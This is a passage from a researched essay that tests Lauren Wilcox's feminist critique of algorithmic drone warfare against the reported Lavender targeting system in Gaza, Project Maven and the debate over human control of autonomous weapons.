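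A defender of Wilcox could reply that "algorithmic" doesn't have to mean software. An algorithm is a procedure for getting from inputs to a result, and people can follow one too. Much of the crew's procedure could fit in a flow chart, since the rules of engagement made "tactical maneuvering" one of the tests for a pre-emptive strike, and the crew sorted people by sex, age and whether they had a weapon.

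This reply defends the word by making it less specific. Gregory quotes a British bomber commander from the Second World War whose crews found the coloured marker on the ground, aimed at it and got away. They were also following a procedure, so on the wider meaning algorithmic war is at least as old as the 1940s, and the term no longer identifies what data and machine intelligence have changed.

The wider meaning also fits the crew's behaviour badly. They argued with the analysts' reports of children, softened them and kept one important doubt to themselves, rather than applying a fixed rule. A simple program for relaying the analysts' messages would have sent "two children" to the air controller unchanged, so someone who wanted more automation could cite Uruzgan in its favour. Wilcox's reasons for doubting that software would remove the bias may still be right, but they have to rest on cases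 in which software did the sorting.

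## How has the argument been used and disputed, and does it fit AI targeting today?

Lucy Suchman makes fuller use of Wilcox's article than any other scholar who cites it. In *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020), she builds on Wilcox's reading of Uruzgan to criticise Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for automating the analysis of drone video. She quotes Wilcox's claim that "greater accuracy of vision is unlikely to serve as a check" on mistakes when the people on the screen are already "felt to be dangerous".

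Suchman adds an explanation of why software suits this kind of suspicion. In 2013 Letitia Long, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, was promoting "activity-based intelligence", which looks for enemies by how they move when their appearance doesn't give them away. Suchman points out that this approach reduces activity to movement, and movement to changes between video frames, which a program can measure. The Predator pilot in Uruzgan reasoned about "tactical" movement in much the same way.

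Wilcox concludes that automation "can only serve to exacerbate" the faults of American targeting. Her figures don't establish this, because they cover strikes that took place before Maven existed. They come from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which counted 3,341 people killed by drones in Pakistan between 2004 and 2015. It identified 52 of them as high-profile targets and 724 as civilians or children, and put the remaining 2,565 under "other". The figures are damning evidence of how little anyone knew about the dead. Wilcox has better support for her conclusion in a 2017 remark she quotes from Eric Schmidt, the former Google chairman who then led a Pentagon advisory board. He said that machine learning needs enormous numbers of examples and that terrorism, fortunately, is very rare. A program that looks for terrorists therefore has few real examples to learn from.

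Other works cite the article only briefly. Gregory's *Tracking and targeting* mentions it as part of a "cascade of essays" on the bodies involved in air strikes. *Toward a Critique of Algorithmic Violence* (Bellanova, Irion and colleagues, 2021) lists it with four other works on algorithms and security but does not discuss it. A mention like that shows only that specialists consider the article part of their field.

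Two remarks in that collective discussion are relevant to Wilcox's argument, though neither is about her. Suchman, one of its six authors, distinguishes an instruction from a line of code. A person who follows an instruction has to work out what it means in the circumstances, whereas code must be unambiguous before a machine can run it. This is another reason to keep the word "algorithmic" for software. Kristina Irion asks whether a critique of algorithmic violence becomes meaningless if it leaves no non-violent alternative. One could ask Wilcox the same question. If every way of watching people makes them into bodies of some kind, she needs to say which ways are worse.

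### Does computation leave race and gender behind?

Mike Hill's book *On Posthuman War* (2022) suggests nearly the opposite. Brandimarte's *Book Review* (2023), written for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, explains that Hill sees people in modern war as the product of calculation rather than as friends or enemies, soldiers or civilians. For example, Hill argues that the US census, by multiplying ethnic categories and their combinations, helped the state to see identity as fluid and every citizen as a potential target. In counterinsurgency and military neuroscience, he finds that measurements of physical things, from the layout of a district to activity in the brain, replace identity categories. He also gives "whiteness" a different meaning, using it for armed civilians whom the military cannot mark as friends (blue) or foes (red).

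On this view, Brandimarte writes, the human being that war computes "exceeds the critical purchase of categories like race and gender". He tells readers to contrast this view with Wilcox's, but he also has doubts about it. Hill calls the human being "formerly neutral" territory that war has now entered, and Brandimarte replies that slavery and racial violence shaped the idea of the human long before computers existed. Slave traders reduced black people to numbers in an inventory, so people have long used calculation to practise racism.

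Brandimarte's history is convincing, but it doesn't refute Hill's point about the present. A program that compares millions of phone records may well group people by patterns that nobody has a word for, and such a group could be much narrower than "men of fighting age". Whether gender then stops mattering depends on what people do with the program's output, which one can check in particular cases.

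### Wilcox on swarms and killer robots

In a later *Feminist Review* article, *Drones, Swarms, and Becoming-Insect*, Wilcox turns to drone swarms, which are groups of drones that solve problems together without a central controller. She argues that the future of war lies with swarms rather than with robots that each replace an idealised male soldier. She expects insect metaphors to become "technologies of racialisation", and notes that people also picture the "terrorist" enemy as a swarm. Much of her material is fiction, including the Borg of *Star Trek* and Charlotte Perkins Gilman's *Herland*, in which she looks for a feminist use of the same imagery.

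In the article, Wilcox extends her interest from the bodies that drones watch to the kind of body a weapon has. Its claim about race is more speculative than the Uruzgan argument. People called their enemies vermin long before drones existed, so a shared metaphor is not enough to show that swarming weapons racialise anybody.

Wilcox took her concerns to AI ethics in "No Humans in the Loop: Killer Robots, Race and AI", a chapter in *Feminist AI* (2023), an Oxford University Press collection that also has a chapter by Hayles. Ericka Johnson's review in *Tecnoscienza* (2025) gives the chapter as the book's example of work on what we mean by "human", while Kimberlyn Harrison's review groups it with chapters that use military history to explain why people associate technology with men. The chapter does not show that AI ethicists have taken up her 2017 article. The uses of that article described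 above are all in security studies and neighbouring fields.

### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described a case that seems well suited to testing her argument. According to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), published jointly with its sister publication Local Call, the Israeli army used a system called Lavender to mark suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones, as potential bombing targets. It marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. Sources told +972 Magazine that in the first weeks of the war the army relied on the system almost completely and did not require officers to examine the underlying intelligence. One source said that people often served as a "rubber stamp", spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male.

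At that speed, one person working eight hours a day could review all 37,000 names in 26 days, whereas a crew in Uruzgan spent more than three hours on three vehicles.

Checking that targets are men makes some sense. If nearly all members of an armed group are men, a woman on the list is probably a mistake, and the check may save her life. But it can't catch men who are listed by mistake. Fortune (2024) gave the system's reported accuracy as 90 per cent, which would mean about 3,700 wrong names on a list of 37,000. If the errors fell on adults at random, around half would be women, and the check would catch about 1,850 of them. However, a system that had learned from known fighters would be unlikely to err at random, and most of the people it wrongly listed would be men. If, for illustration, 95 per cent of the wrong names belonged to men, the check would catch 185 errors and miss 3,515.

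The Israeli military disputes the whole description. In its reply to the *Guardian*, which also covered the story, it denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. It also rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

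Some of the military's account contradicts +972 directly, since a database that only collates reports does not mark anyone. The two accounts of the analysts' role could both be true, because the military described what its directives require and the sources described what officers did in the first weeks of a war. According to an interview with Abraham reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the military had also acknowledged in November 2023 that it used "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". That is hard to reconcile with a general picture of passive databases, although a target can be a building as well as a person.

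Fortune could not verify the accounts, and the sources were anonymous. An analyst at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, likewise cautioned in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them, though he thought the evidence pointed to more concern with speed than accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. It remains unverified how Lavender weighed its data, whether sex was one of its inputs, how common the 20-second review was, and how many people died because Lavender wrongly marked someone.

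If the sources are right, Lavender supplies what was missing in Uruzgan, because in Gaza software did the sorting and a human confirmed the target's sex. This would be a very clear instance of gender being put, in Wilcox's phrase, "into the service of the violence". It would also count against the stronger version of Hill's view. The program may have used patterns that no ordinary category captures, but the person deciding whether to trust it relied on sex, one of the oldest categories.

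The case supports the rest of her theory less well. A 20-second review leaves little evidence of what the reviewer saw or felt. The evidence on race is also indirect. Everyone on the reported list was Palestinian, so ethnicity can't explain why the system marked one resident and not another. Ethnicity may help explain why officers accepted so little checking, but the anonymous accounts don't show whether it did.

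### Project Maven

A smaller American case tests the sentence Suchman quotes. Google worked on Maven's image recognition until its employees protested in 2018, and the data company Palantir later took a leading role. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the casualty monitor Airwars, Shabibi (2026) retells an episode Katrina Manson revealed in a book this year. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, most American sensors were pointed at his compound. Maven's software detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers driving home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

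If Barakat's account is accurate, better vision made things worse, because it gave the commander one more thing to attack without much more information about it. The software correctly detected a vehicle, but that is a different task from judging the people in it. This is close to what Wilcox predicted, although nothing in the episode shows that gender affected the decision.

Shabibi also reports that civilian deaths rose when the US military introduced the software, and finds no evidence that it reduced harm. His analysis concentrates on Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. These findings undercut officials' promises of greater precision, but they don't prove that the software caused the rise. Which strikes used Maven is still classified, and the Trump administration had already exempted parts of Somalia from Obama's rules on protecting civilians in March 2017, as Suchman notes.

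Maven is now a general tool of the American military. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence feeds for commanders and speeds up targeting. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that it had more than 100,000 users by September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January. Much of the growth came with Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said Maven helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, about 340 a day. In March, the deputy defense secretary ordered that Maven become a program of record, an established part of the defence budget, by the end of the fiscal year. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, reports that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data.

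### What is a human in the loop worth?

Both Lavender, as +972 describes it, and the strike in Barisha had a human in the loop, so neither involved an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. But the debate over autonomous weapons is also about the human's role. Diplomats negotiating over them have concentrated on "meaningful human control", roughly the idea that a person must understand and direct an attack well enough to be responsible for it.

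Many critics of autonomous weapons see that control as a necessary safeguard. Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic argue it matters that machines "lack a conception of the value of life". Marta Bo says that obeying the laws of war takes "more than object recognition and classification", and that it is difficult to train a system to recognise people who are wounded or surrendering.

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, answers them in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). He would permit an autonomous weapon only where it obeys the laws of war at least as well as human soldiers do, and the state that wants to use it would have to prove this. He thinks autonomous weapons could meet this standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but that in dense cities they may take decades to meet it or never do so.

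Heller's case rests partly on the form of the law, which generally relies on things one can see, such as a uniform, raised hands or a white flag, because soldiers are bad at reading minds. He accepts that some situations need human judgement, such as two boys playing with toy guns. He also argues that machines are easier to train, because soldiers need to prepare for the fear of death, a major cause of bad decisions in combat that no exercise can realistically reproduce, and machines do not. He asks what the moral objection to autonomous weapons is if they would kill fewer civilians.

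Other scholars doubt the safeguard because the human brings the same categories as the system. Bode and Bhila (2024), in *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems*, locate bias both in the technology and in how its users rely on data. *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), a chapter in an Oxford handbook on women and international law, criticizes negotiators for invoking human control without asking which humans are involved and which are absent. In *Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Suchman treats human control as a question of democratic government rather than military operations.

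Wilcox's argument, like Amoore and Raley's use of it, belongs with these doubts. Heller accepts the part about people. He thinks human soldiers are full of bias and almost impossible to correct, and takes this as a reason to look to machines. Pointing out that machines are biased too doesn't answer him, because he asks only which of the two does less harm.

A better answer to Heller is that he needs an accurate count of the civilians killed on each side of the comparison, and a rule that counts dead men as combatants would hide most of the weapon's errors. Heller puts the burden of proof on the state, but the state also keeps the records. His point about visible signs is also weakest in the wars Wilcox writes about, where fighters often wear no uniform.

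A human reviewer can still be useful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares future officers at the US Military Academy with members of the public, describes how people may trust a machine too much or dismiss it too soon. It also notes how little behavioural research there is on excessive trust in military settings. The Florida analysts were cautious over Uruzgan while the crew was eager, which suggests that a second opinion may be most useful when it comes from somebody who doesn't share the first person's expectations and has the power to stop the attack. A 20-second check of a target's sex doesn't provide that kind of second opinion.

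Feminist policy groups disagree about whether such improvements are worth pursuing. In *Does Military AI Have Gender?*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, Chandler (2021) proposed a gender-based review of military AI. DCAF (2026), a Geneva centre for security governance, brought together 36 experts, including military lawyers, to discuss how gender analysis could help armed forces obey the laws of war. In *Militarising Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Centre for Feminist Foreign Policy distinguishes keeping a human in the loop from meaningful human control. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) has told the UN that governance is too weak to withstand the developers' pursuit of profit and power, and that a ban on military AI is the only responsible option. These groups share some of Wilcox's concerns but did not necessarily get them from her.

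A gender review of Lavender could have found out how many wrongly marked men the reviewers caught. WILPF's pessimism also has some basis, because an army can decline to collect such numbers or keep them secret.
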